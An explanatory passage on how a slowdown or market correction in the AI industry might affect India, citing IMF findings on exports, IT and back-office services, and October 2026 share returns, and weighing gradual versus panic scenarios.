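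If the AI boom ended, India would also lose fewer exports than the countries that sell AI hardware. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF found the strongest economies had close ties to the AI hardware industry and little exposure to high energy prices, while energy importers with few links to AI were in the hardest position. India imports most of its oil and makes little AI hardware, so it has gained less from the boom. Global interest rates, which Malhotra sees as a concern for India, could also ease if AI companies borrowed less.

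Business Today's *IMF warns AI market correction could hit India* (2026) reports that the IMF warned a correction in AI shares could hurt India and identified risks to the country's IT and back-office industries. Indian IT companies sell many of their services to American businesses, which might cut their budgets in a slowdown. Investors who lose money in one market often sell shares in others, and may prefer US government bonds to Indian shares.

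The threat to back-office work depends partly on how well AI works. If AI can answer customers' questions and process invoices, Indian companies could lose that work even while American capex keeps rising. If AI can't do this work well, the jobs are safer, but the companies' customers may have less to spend.

October's returns gave some support to the optimists' view that money will move to India. Emerging-market shares fell 6.6%, while India's two main share indexes rose 1.9% and 2.7%, even with oil at $115 a barrel. But one month is a small sample, and SBI Funds, which sells Indian investments, has an interest in that view. AI shares in Asia fell in October without a sharp cut in capex or a US recession, so the month didn't test how Indian shares would respond to either.

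Both views can be right for different kinds of slowdown. If investors gradually moved money out of AI, India could attract some of it without losing many exports. In a panic, they would probably sell Indian shares along with everything else, and Indian IT companies would lose business as their American customers cut costs.
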